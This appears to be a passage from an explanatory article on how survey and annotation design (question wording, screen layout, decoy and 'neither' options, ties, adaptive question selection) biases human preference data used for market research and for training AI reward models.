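The researchers tried three ways of making people's choices fit a given assumption. Showing one of the two quantities, points collected or regret, next to each drive clearly worked, even though nobody told people to use it. Training people to calculate the quantity also clearly worked. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per version, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" detectably shifted choices towards points collected. Asking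 "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not detectably shift them towards regret.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people think about where each drive would lead on average, but it shifted their choices significantly towards regret.

Training had limits too. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged drives in a new game about a spaceship, the lesson about points collected carried over but the lesson about regret did not. People who had learned to calculate regret said they found it harder to concentrate, so the researchers suspect that the effort tired them. In the original game, people trained to go by points collected did so reliably, but the algorithm still learned the scoring rules comparatively poorly from their choices. The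 researchers think such choices sometimes reveal too little about the rules.

The researchers knew the right scores in the game because they had set them, but nobody has such scores for an answer about cycling bags. Most training comparisons also concern single responses, where the rival ways of judging a drive mostly give the same result. They can give different results for AI agents that work through many steps, because an annotator can judge a step by its result or by whether it was sensible to try. More generally, if people follow a figure just because it is on the screen, a developer who displays each response's word count or automatic safety score should expect annotators to use it.

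### One screen or two

Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of a labelling task can by itself change a model trained on the labels. In late 2022, 917 Americans labelled 3,000 tweets as offensive, hateful, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions and tweets.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
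| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because an annotator who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. With about 9,000 labels per layout, the gap between 29.6% and 28.2% barely exceeds the margin of error, which would be wider if it accounted for the similarity among one person's labels.

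The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They tested the five models on new tweets with labels from all five layouts. The single-screen model identified offensive language with 77.2% accuracy, and the others with 79.2% to 80.2%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the single-screen model's agreement with the other four was 0.68 to 0.75, while their agreement with one another was 0.86 to 0.90. Different people labelled the tweets in each layout, so some disagreement was inevitable, but that applies to all five models and can't easily explain why one differed more than the rest.

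However, the models were no better at predicting labels from the layout they were trained on than labels from the others, so they don't seem to have learned five different definitions of offensive. The experiment is also old for the field, and it concerned labels for single tweets, not comparisons.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), four members of the same team later studied people who check an AI system's work. The 2,784 participants reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Some only had to say when a suggestion was wrong, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

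Many annotation screens attach extra work to certain answers in the same way. If annotators must write a sentence explaining each factual error they report, they will probably report fewer. Requiring a sentence after every answer removes this reason to leave errors unreported, but it slows the whole job.

### What randomising can remove

Shuffling which side each response appears on works because the bias then helps each response half the time. Randomising a question's wording doesn't cancel its effect in this way. If half the annotators say which response is more helpful and half say which they would rather receive, the pooled data mix answers to two different questions. Averaging the five layouts for tweets gives a hate-speech rate of 30%, but that figure is no more correct than 26.8% or 33.5%. Randomising the wording or layout is still useful because it shows the developer how much the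 results depend on a decision that might otherwise go unnoticed.

What a developer can do therefore depends on who or what determines each feature.

| Feature | Determined by | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the screen | Software | Shuffle it and record it |
| Bullet points and headings | Model, but software can change them | Show both responses in the same style, or vary the style at random |
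| Wording of the question, number of screens | Developer | Compare versions and pick the one closest to how people will use the system |
| How widely responses differ | Choice of models | Include responses of more varied quality |
| Length, tone, favourable wording, order of points | Model | Write controlled versions and check them against results |

Developers can fix the features in the first two rows without knowing what annotators value. Those in the last row are the hardest to fix, and they are the ones a language model can most easily change to win comparisons. Survey researchers rarely faced this problem, because they wrote the descriptions themselves and had no stake in which bag won.

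The developer can compare two wordings of a question with a small experiment. About 1,500 judgements under each wording are enough to detect a drop from 60% to 55% in how often annotators choose the longer response, or somewhat more if each annotator contributes many of them.

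## The other options shown, and the lack of a "neither" answer

A respondent's choice between two laptop bags also depends on what else is on the screen. A third bag can draw people towards one of the first two, and a "neither" button can change which bag looks more popular. Like survey designers, AI developers choose how many responses to show an annotator and which answers to accept.

### Red buses and blue buses

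Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. But the logit formula gives each option a third of the commuters because all three have equal value, so it predicts that repainting the buses will reduce the share who drive from a half to a third.

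The formula assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, meaning the ratio between the chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. For options A and B, the ratio is exp(V_A) / exp(V_B), because the sum over all options cancels. A new option must therefore take customers from the others in proportion to their shares, whereas real products take them mostly from similar products. If a company's bag splits the market evenly with a rival's, the formula predicts that adding a second colour will raise the company's share from 50% to 67%.

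Estimating part-worths for each person reduces the problem. A committed driver values the car highly, so adding a blue bus hardly changes the forecast for them. A standard reward model lacks this protection because it uses one score for everyone.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead a developer who shows annotators more than two responses at once. Suppose 60% of annotators want a detailed answer and 40% want a brief one. The screen shows two detailed answers, about equally good, and one brief one. The 60% split evenly, so each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the brief one gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these shares scores the brief answer higher than either detailed one by ln(0.4 / 0.3), or 0.29, although most annotators wanted detail. If the screen had shown one answer of each kind, the model would have scored the detailed answer higher.

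Xu and colleagues tested this on a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave brief answers and GPT-4 gave fuller ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who picked a fuller answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. One trained on sets of three fuller answers and one brief answer predicted fewer than half, which is worse than random guessing.

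Splitting each choice from a larger set into pairwise wins, which they suggest might help, would not help in the example with three answers. Of 100 annotators, the 60 who pick a detailed answer each record one win over the brief answer, and the 40 who pick the brief answer each record two wins over detailed ones. The brief answer still leads, by 80 wins to 60. If annotators rank all three answers instead, the detailed ones win 120 of the 200 comparisons with the brief one, or 60%, which matches the share of annotators who prefer a detailed answer. OpenAI collected rankings of this kind for InstructGPT.

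### Decoys and middle options

A third option can also change what people think of the first two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among products such as cars, beers and restaurants. Some choices included a decoy, which was clearly worse than one option (the target) but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding them raised the target's share by 9 percentage points on average, which is known as the attraction effect.

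The result violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. This rule is weaker than independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding the blue bus is consistent with regularity because it only takes passengers from other options. A decoy instead makes the option it most resembles more popular.

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) repeated the test with 372 students. In one question, one six-pack of beer cost $1.90 with a quality rating of 65, and another cost $2.80 with a rating of 75.

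| Third beer | Chose the $1.90 beer | Chose the $2.80 beer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 69% |
| $2.20, quality 65 (worse than the $1.90 beer) | 43% | 55% |
| $3.10, quality 75 (worse than the $2.80 beer) | 19% | 77% |

Simonson also found a compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it is in the middle. A $299 television got 48% of choices when it stood between a better $350 set and a worse $146 one, but 23% when it was not the middle option. Across eleven such products, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

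Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide look for a choice they can justify. Being plainly better than another option is a good reason to choose something, whatever one's tastes, and a middle option feels safe. Students who expected the class to see and judge their choices showed a stronger attraction effect, but their compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which could be chance. Annotators often work under similar conditions, because developers check their answers and sometimes ask them to explain them.

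### The dispute over realistic options

Most experiments on the attraction effect described products with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or chose between films they knew. None of the studies found the effect. Decoys were as likely to hurt the similar option as to help it. For example, adding a spring water with a disgusting joke name cut the share of an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%.

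They then changed only the way the options were shown. People chose between a safe bet and a riskier one with a bigger prize, sometimes with a decoy that was worse than the risky bet. When the chance of winning appeared as a number, the decoy raised the risky bet's share from 14% to 28%. When it appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the decoy raised the share only from 24% to 26%.

Huber and colleagues replied that the effect needs certain conditions. For instance, people must notice that the decoy is worse and must not already strongly prefer one of the main options. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) reports that a later team met those conditions with films and found an effect of exactly zero. The paper defends the effect with experiments on simple shapes. It found an attraction effect with star shapes, where the decoy was much easier to tell from the target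 than from the competitor, and none with rectangles, where this difference was smaller. Describing products with numbers doesn't guarantee the effect either. Hayes (2023) did so in *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* and found that decoys reliably pushed people away from the target.

Market researchers have more reason to worry about decoys than AI developers do, because a conjoint survey is usually a table of numbers and short labels. Annotators read whole responses, which are more like the drinks and photographs in these experiments, though none of the experiments used AI responses. A developer who shows automatic quality scores beside each response would bring the task closer to the conditions in which decoys work.

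### When only two responses are shown

Most reward models learn from pairs, but both effects, in their usual form, require a third option. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) points out that when there are only two options, neither is more extreme than the other.

A third option can affect choices even when it isn't available. In Simonson's question about calculator batteries, students saw an extra battery that they could not choose. One of the available batteries got 66% of choices when the extra one put it in the middle and 40% when it did not. A model answer displayed for reference might affect annotators in the same way. People may also have their own idea of what counts as the middle. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) discusses options that seem balanced or average by a standard that does not come from the other options. An annotator who has read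 hundreds of responses probably has such a standard for length or caution, though nobody seems to have tested whether it affects their choices.

Adding a third response to the training data can change which of two responses scores higher, even if nobody's opinion of those two changes. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a short answer first, a long one second and a very long one last. The other 40% rank the long one first, the very long one second and the short one last. The developer shows every pair equally often.

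| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Short against long | Short wins 60% |
| Short against very long | Short wins 60% |
| Long against very long | Long wins 100% |

The short answer beats each of the others, but the long one wins 70% of its comparisons on average and the short one only 60%. When every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, so it scores the long answer highest. Without the very long answer, the model would have ranked the short one first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal like this in a simulation with invented preferences. RLHF favoured the majority's choice when there were two responses, but the other response when there were three.

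Xu and colleagues describe a related problem in inclusive learning, a training method meant to make a model express each idea in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another, and each idea has ten equally good wordings. The trained model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second idea has a hundred wordings instead, the model expresses the first only 13% of the time, because the method treats each wording as a separate option, like the blue bus. Longer ideas can be worded in more ways, so they expect the method to favour long answers.

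### Two good answers or two bad ones

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two values, a forced comparison can't show whether either response is any good. The short and long answers about cycling bags score 2.1 and 0.9, a difference of 1.2. Two poor answers that score −0.9 and −2.1 differ by the same amount. Adding a "neither is good enough" button, with its value set to zero, makes it possible to tell the two pairs apart.

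| | Better answer | Worse answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair (2.1 and 0.9), forced choice | 77% | 23% | – |
| Bad pair (−0.9 and −2.1), forced choice | 77% | 23% | – |
| Good pair, with the button | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Bad pair, with the button | 27% | 8% | 65% |

A "neither" option gives the scores a fixed zero point. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often people choose it and how often they choose neither, so a positive score means that it is usually good enough. Rho and Lee (2025) propose training reward models this way in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. What counts as good enough depends on the request, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they would not accept in a factual answer.

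This matters when a system writes several drafts and sends the user the one that scores highest. With an ordinary reward model, it sends one even if every draft is bad. Writing more drafts can make things worse, because each bad draft gives the scoring model another chance to make a mistake. If the model wrongly approves 2% of bad drafts, and its mistakes are independent, at least one of 32 bad drafts will get through 48% of the time. Rho and Lee's system writes drafts in small batches and sends nothing unless one passes the threshold. In tests on film-review text, it sent 70% fewer unacceptable responses than the usual method. With different settings that made it stop at the first acceptable draft, it was 22% faster instead.

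Developers sometimes collect "neither" answers and then discard them. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, but Wang and colleagues removed those cases when they cleaned the data. Removing only some of them also distorts the scores. If a developer drops half the "neither" answers to balance the dataset, every score rises by ln 2, or about 0.7, so a response that should score −0.5 scores about 0.2 and looks acceptable.

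### What people do when they can decline

In surveys, a "neither" option also changes the relative shares of the other options. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003) that it took a larger fraction of choices from middle options and from options that were average in every respect, whereas the logit formula predicts the same fraction from each. The compromise effect became weaker and the attraction effect stronger. Their explanation is that undecided people pick a safe middle option when they have to choose, and decline when they can. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, so fewer of them need to decline.

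Suppose 40 of 100 people choose a middling bag and 30 choose each of two others. When a "neither" option is added, 20 people switch to it from the middling bag and five switch from each of the others. The middling bag's share among people who still choose a bag falls from 40% to 29%, which moves it from first place to last. A bland AI answer could win forced comparisons for the same reason, because annotators with no real preference may find it the easiest to defend.

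Someone who chooses "neither" does not say which option was less bad. Of 100 annotators who see the bad pair in the table, only about 35 would compare the two answers. Market researchers often use a dual-response question instead, in which the respondent first picks the best option and then says whether they would really buy it. Every question then gives a comparison, and the second answer gives the zero point. This format improved Wlömert and Eggers's forecasts of who would sign up for a music streaming service. An AI developer could ask "Which is better?" and then "Is it good enough to send?" The first answer is still a forced choice, so the developer should check whether the ranking changes when it uses only pairs where the second answer was yes.

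### Ties

An annotator who likes two responses equally needs a "tie" option, which is different from "neither". Without one, they must either choose at random or fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer response. Random choices do no harm if the responses really are equal, but a habit makes the data show a preference the annotator doesn't have.

Statisticians can model ties by assuming that people report a preference only when the difference they feel exceeds some threshold d:

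P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B − d))]

The chance of choosing B over A has the same form with the two values swapped, and the remaining probability goes to ties. With the usual difference of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5, 67% choose the short answer, 15% choose the long one and 18% call it a tie. A developer who discards the ties sees the short answer win 81% of the time and estimates a difference of about 1.5. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives about 1.1, which is closer to the true difference of 1.2.

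With a single tie button, an annotator's "tie" may still mean that both responses are excellent, that both are useless, or that the annotator can't tell which is right. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous AI models, has offered separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Its early ranking code counted both votes as ties, which is reasonable for ranking models but discards information about whether either answer was acceptable.

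### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is probably the largest conjoint study ever run, and its results depend heavily on an answer that participants weren't offered. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website where people decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in nine ways, including age, sex, social status and number. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. The researchers estimated the average effect of each attribute on these decisions, hoping to inform how such machines should behave.

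The effect of age was 0.49, meaning that when the young were on one side and the old on the other, people spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. This could happen if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% thought age should not count and chose at random, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of people want cars to favour the young.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) tested this by adding an option to treat the two groups equally. Most people chose it when the groups differed in traits such as age, sex or status. Forced choices had made it look as if the public wanted cars to discriminate, when many people mainly wanted them not to.

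The forced answers still have meaning despite this result. A car that can't avoid both groups has to do something, and "treat them equally" could mean choosing at random, staying in the lane or saving the larger group. Some people may also pick the equal option because it sounds fair or spares them an unpleasant decision. The forced version measures which way people lean if age has to count, while the version with the extra answer measures whether they think it should count at all, which a designer needs to know first. Annotators face a similar forced choice when they compare two politically slanted answers but would rather have had a neutral one.

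### Neutral answers from language models

Researchers who study AI models' preferences must also decide which answers to allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 language models say they value with what they choose in specific situations. They first asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflicted, and ranked 16 values from each set of answers.

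When the models had to choose every time, the two rankings often disagreed. For one large Llama model, the correlation between them was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers ranked the values using only its definite answers. They conclude that the forced answers had included many weak preferences that were poor predictors of later choices.

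Allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas as well brought the correlation near or below zero for many models. Some models declined to take a side in nearly every dilemma, which left few choices for building a ranking. The low correlation may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than a conflict between what the models say and what they choose. Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model's consistency just because one of them allowed "depends" as an answer.

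It is unclear how far this applies to people, since a model may have learned in training to answer "depends" whenever a question sounds controversial. But it suggests keeping neutral answers in the analysis and asking separately which way the respondent leans, as the dual-response question does, rather than choosing between a forced answer and none.

### Responses nobody gets to see

A "neither" button can show that annotators want something else, but it can't show what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, comparing them will never reveal this difference.

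To see how common this is, the researchers had people in five countries choose among responses written to express contrasting values, such as traditional or religious versus secular, and security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely, but the 21 language models' English responses were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one that stressed security.

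Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Models trained on choices among responses written this way learned all four kinds of preference better than models trained on PRISM, whose responses came from 21 different models. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. The researchers used the "diverse values" prompt to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons.

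More varied options bring back some problems known from market research. Making responses differ more in their values will make values seem more important relative to, say, accuracy, just as a wider range of prices makes price seem more important. The survey in five countries also showed a balanced response alongside one from each extreme, an arrangement that produces compromise effects. People's average choices clustered around the balanced position, and some of that clustering may come from this arrangement. If so, people differ even more than the survey suggests. The researchers could check by showing some people only the two extremes, with a button for "neither".

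## Questions chosen from earlier answers

A survey with fixed questions wastes some of them. A respondent who has twice refused to pay $30 more for a bag with a handle and a boot will probably refuse a third time, so asking again teaches the researcher almost nothing. An adaptive survey uses each answer to pick the next question, so that people spend their time on choices that are still hard to predict. AI developers also have reason to avoid wasted questions, because they pay for every comparison.

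Choosing questions based on earlier answers can cause endogeneity bias. Each new question depends partly on any mistakes in those answers, and this can bias the estimates. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much this matters.

### Pairs that look equal

The best-known adaptive method is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, which brought in 37% of Sawtooth Software's sales in 2001. It begins with direct questions about how much each attribute matters, which give a rough set of part-worths. The software then searches for two products whose total values are nearly equal on those part-worths, a criterion researchers call utility balance. The respondent rates how strongly they prefer one to the other, and the software revises the part-worths and searches again. Suppose the current estimates are 28 points for the handle, 27 for the colour and 54 for a $30 saving. The software might offer a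 bag with the handle and the better colour at $100 against a plain one at $70, because the handle and colour together are worth 55 points, almost the same as the saving.

When respondents only pick a winner, researchers have a good statistical reason to balance the options, making them about equally likely to be chosen. If the chance of picking bag A is P, the information in the answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when nine people in ten would pick A. The information also grows with the size of the differences between the bags, so researchers learn nothing from two identical bags, even though they are perfectly balanced. The best pairs have large differences that nearly cancel. Hauser and Toubia cite a design in which rearranging 15 pairs increased the number of nearly balanced pairs from 0 to 11 and improved efficiency, a measure of precision per answer,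 by 33%.

But this argument doesn't hold for ratings, which are what Adaptive Conjoint Analysis collects. If every pair were perfectly balanced and every respondent answered "no preference", the researcher could double all the part-worths, or set them all to zero, without contradicting any answer. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, the adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design. People also didn't answer the adaptive questions more carefully, as the random error in their ratings was 16% larger than for fixed questions in the laptop bag data.

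### Cutting down the possibilities

Polyhedral methods use geometry to pick questions. If a handle and a mesh pocket are each worth between $0 and $40 to a respondent, the possible pairs of values form a square, with the handle's value along the bottom and the pocket's up the side. The respondent then chooses between a bag with a handle and the same bag without one for $20 less. Choosing the handle implies that it is worth at least $20 to them, which rules out the left half of the square. The remaining area is 20 wide and 40 tall, so the next question should be about the pocket, whose value is now less certain.

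With more attributes, the square becomes a many-sided solid, or polyhedron, which gives the method its name. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester look for questions whose answers are about equally likely and that cut the solid across its longest direction. Sixteen questions that each halve the solid would leave 1/65,536 of it. Their simulations suggest that the method works best when people differ a lot and answer accurately. MIT's business school used the method in a survey that informed its executive programme.

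The method's weakness is that it treats every answer as true. A respondent who values the handle at $15 might take it by mistake in the first question. The method then rules out every value below $20, and later answers can't bring the estimate back to $15. Such mistakes are common. The 77% repeat agreement in political surveys implies that people misreport about 13% of their choices. At that rate, only about one respondent in ten would answer sixteen questions without an error.

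Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, therefore keep the rejected part of the solid but give it less weight. If people pick the better of two options 85% of the time and a question splits the possibilities evenly, the answer leaves 85% of the weight on the side it favors and 15% on the other. Later answers can shift the weight back. This method chose better questions in simulations where the original had done badly. Results from a field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in three countries were also encouraging.

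### How picking questions inflates the estimates

Even when a method allows for mistakes in the answers, the choice of questions may add an error of its own. The smallest possible example has two features, a handle truly worth 2 to a respondent and a pocket truly worth 1. The first question asks how much more the handle is worth than the pocket. The true answer is 1, but the respondent's answer is off by +2 or −2 with equal chance, so the respondent says 3 or −1. The next question measures, without error, the value of whichever feature now looks less valuable. The researcher then infers the other feature's value from the two answers.

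| First answer | Measured next | Estimate for the handle | Estimate for the pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pocket | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | Handle | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 3 | 2 |
| True value | | 2 | 1 |

Both estimates are too high by 1 on average. That inflates the pocket's value by 100% and the handle's by only 50%, so the pocket seems to be worth two thirds as much as the handle when it is worth half as much. If the survey had always measured the pocket, the estimates for the handle would have been 4 and 0, which average to the correct 2. The adaptive version is biased because the error in the first answer always ends up in the estimate for the feature that looks more valuable, and that feature looks more valuable partly because of the error.

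Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse, in which auction winners tend to have overestimated the value of what they bought. In a longer survey, the pair that looks most evenly matched usually does so partly by chance, so the respondent's rating is stronger than predicted and tends to raise the estimated part-worths. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* contains a general proof for two features, in which the two biases are again equal in size.

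For larger surveys, Hauser and Toubia used simulation. They gave 1,000 identical imaginary respondents true part-worths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and had each answer 20 adaptive questions. The estimates were 18% too high for the two smallest part-worths and about 12% too high for the largest. Price was one of the two smallest, which matters because its part-worth is used to convert the others into money. A protective boot worth $150 appeared to be worth $142, so a maker who could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out. When they kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared, which is strong evidence that it comes from the link between errors and later questions.

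The real laptop bag data are harder to interpret. Hauser and Toubia compared the 88 respondents who got fixed questions with 80 others who got adaptive ones. Part-worths averaged 42% larger in the adaptive group. The handle was valued at about $15.50 with fixed questions and $28 with adaptive ones, a large enough difference to change the decision about a handle that costs $20. But the simulated bias was only 12% to 18%, so something else must have contributed. The groups contained different people, and the bag's size alone accounts for more than a third of the increase. Respondents may also have spread their answers over the whole rating scale, which exaggerates differences when every pair is close. In theory, smaller part-worths should be inflated more, but this did not reliably happen.

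Pooling everyone's answers to the same adaptive questions can produce the opposite error, making part-worths look too small instead of too large. Suppose buyers' values for the handle and the pocket are both spread evenly from $10 to $20, and nobody makes mistakes. After the first answer, the survey measures the feature each person cares about less. Those measurements average $13.33, but each feature's true average is $15. In a simulation with varied tastes, pooled estimates from adaptive questions were 41% too low. In the laptop bag data, they were 53% lower than those from fixed questions.

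All of these results concern ratings. Hauser and Toubia also simulated adaptive surveys that used polyhedral questions and asked for choices, and they detected no difference in bias between these surveys and ones with fixed questions. AI developers mostly train on choices, so they have less reason to worry about this bias than its reputation suggests.

### The reply from the likelihood

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that researchers can ignore the bias once they have the data, provided they analyse it properly. Their argument uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible set of part-worths. For a survey with two questions it is the product of three factors:

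P(first answer, given the part-worths) × P(second question, given the first answer) × P(second answer, given the second question and the part-worths)

The middle factor describes how the software picks questions. The software has access only to the first answer, not to the part-worths, so this factor is the same for every set of part-worths the researcher might consider and drops out when the researcher compares them.

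In the two-feature example, suppose the first answer is 3 and the pocket is then measured at 1. The handle could be worth 2, with an error of +2 in the first answer, or 6, with an error of −2. A researcher who had planned from the start to measure the pocket would have the same two possibilities.

Both sides are right, because they average over different things. Hauser and Toubia hold the true values at 2 and 1 and average over many repetitions of the survey, which gives a mean estimate of 3 for the handle. Liu, Otter and Allenby hold the answers fixed at 3 and 1 and average over everyone who might have given them. If people who value the handle at 2 and at 6 are equally common, those who give these answers value it at 4 on average, which is the estimate in the table. If the researcher knows that hardly anyone values a handle at 6, the estimate should be nearer 2.

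In practice, the likelihood argument supports fitting one set of values to all respondents' answers together, but not averaging separate estimates for each respondent. Suppose 1,000 respondents all have true values of 2 for the handle and 1 for the pocket. Averaging their separate estimates gives 3 and 2, and recruiting more respondents doesn't help. Fitting all the answers together gives 2 and 1, because the first answers average 1, and the direct measurements all come out at 2 for the handle and 1 for the pocket.

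### What the reply requires

Fitting one set of values works only if everyone has the same values. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to choices and to people whose values differ. They also applied it to recommender systems, which show more of what a person seems to like, whereas an adaptive survey makes the chosen option less attractive to find the point at which the person switches.

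They found that estimates approach the true values as the data grow if three conditions hold. The first questions must not depend on the person's preferences. The analysis must include every answer that influenced a later question. And the model must be correct, including its description of how people differ. Even then, estimates from a small sample can be somewhat inaccurate.

Danaf and colleagues demonstrated the second condition with 10,000 simulated travellers who chose among monthly transport plans. The first two menus were random. After that, the system showed each traveller the three plans out of ten that it predicted they would like best. The average traveller would pay $100 a month for access to public transport. The table shows what the analysis found.

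| Latest menu included | Estimate from all menus | Estimate without the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Third | $96 | $191 |
| Fourth | $96 | $133 |
| Eighth | $98 | $104 |

Travellers who chose public transport in the first two menus saw more of it in the third. An analyst who discards those two menus doesn't know that the system was already showing more public transport to the people who favoured it, and so overestimates how much travellers in general like it. The bias shrank as the number of menus grew. With data up to the sixteenth menu, the estimate for public transport was right, but travellers' general reluctance to subscribe was still estimated at $42 instead of $50.

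Analysts can easily break this condition by accident. For example, a survey might show cars only to people who said they would consider buying one, and the analyst might then leave that opening question out of the model. Danaf and colleagues suggest that the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulations arose in a similar way, because the analysis omitted the direct ratings that had guided the choice of pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging separate estimates in the two-feature example still gives a biased result, even though that example uses every answer.

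### Adaptive surveys against fixed ones

A bias in the part-worths might be acceptable if adaptive surveys predict choices better. In 2024, marketing researchers tested adaptive surveys together with incentive alignment, where a respondent's choice determines what they receive. In one of their experiments, people recruited online in Germany answered one of four surveys about food processors. They then chose from several sets of real products, with a one in 30 chance of winning what they picked. The table shows how often each survey predicted those choices, averaged over three sets in which guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

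| | Fixed questions | Adaptive survey |
|---|---|---|
| Survey choices had no consequences | 23% | 38% |
| Survey choices could count | 32% | 46% |

The gains from incentive alignment and adaptive surveys are roughly additive, which makes sense if the two methods fix different problems. Incentive alignment motivates people to think about their answers, and an adaptive survey shows them products that are worth considering. An experiment on pizza menus with 278 people also found that combining the two methods predicted best.

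The experiments can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the questions. In the adaptive survey, people first designed their ideal product, then said which similar products they would consider, and finally chose among those in a knockout tournament. The ordinary survey had none of these stages, and the version that combined both improvements took the longest. Better predictions also don't prove that the part-worths are unbiased, because a forecast can pick the right winner even if it overstates the margin. Still, such large gains in accuracy would be surprising if endogeneity bias were severe in surveys of this type.

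### Starting guesses from a language model

An adaptive survey needs a starting estimate of each respondent's preferences. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis gets it from direct ratings, and other methods use the choices of earlier respondents, which a company with a new product doesn't have. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) used a language model instead. They gave the model a description of a traveller and asked, for example, how many Swiss francs that person would pay to save an hour of travel. They converted the answers into part-worths, then revised these using the person's own choices.

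They tested the method on seven existing datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, holding out 100 people from each. Before it saw any of a person's choices, its accuracy in predicting them was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than with a start that used no information. The largest gain was for trips in London, where accuracy rose from 22% to 62%. A statistical model fitted to data from about 1,200 other Londoners reached 78%.

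The advantage was brief, and on three of the seven datasets the gain in accuracy disappeared after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model's guess. The answer was between about 6 and 40 when they scored the probabilities the model assigned to choices, but six or fewer on all but one dataset when they counted correct predictions. Most of the guess's value came from general information about what travellers or car buyers want, and details about the individual added little.

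When asked for a plausible range around each figure, the model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. The researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the method learned properly. Suppose the model estimates that an hour is worth $40 to someone, give or take $2.50, while the person's own choices imply $20, give or take $10. Weighting each figure by its precision gives $38.80, so the person's choices hardly count. If the model's margin is widened 16-fold, to $40, the result is $21.20.

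A guess of this kind has one advantage over direct ratings: it contains none of the respondent's own errors. But if it uses the respondent's age or income, the final analysis should include that information too, because it may be related to what the respondent wants.

### Choosing which AI responses to compare

A developer with a million pairs of responses and money for 10,000 judgements has to decide which pairs to show annotators. In active preference learning, the developer uses the current reward model to help choose them. The simplest rule, taken from utility balance, is to choose pairs in which the reward model gives both responses about the same score.

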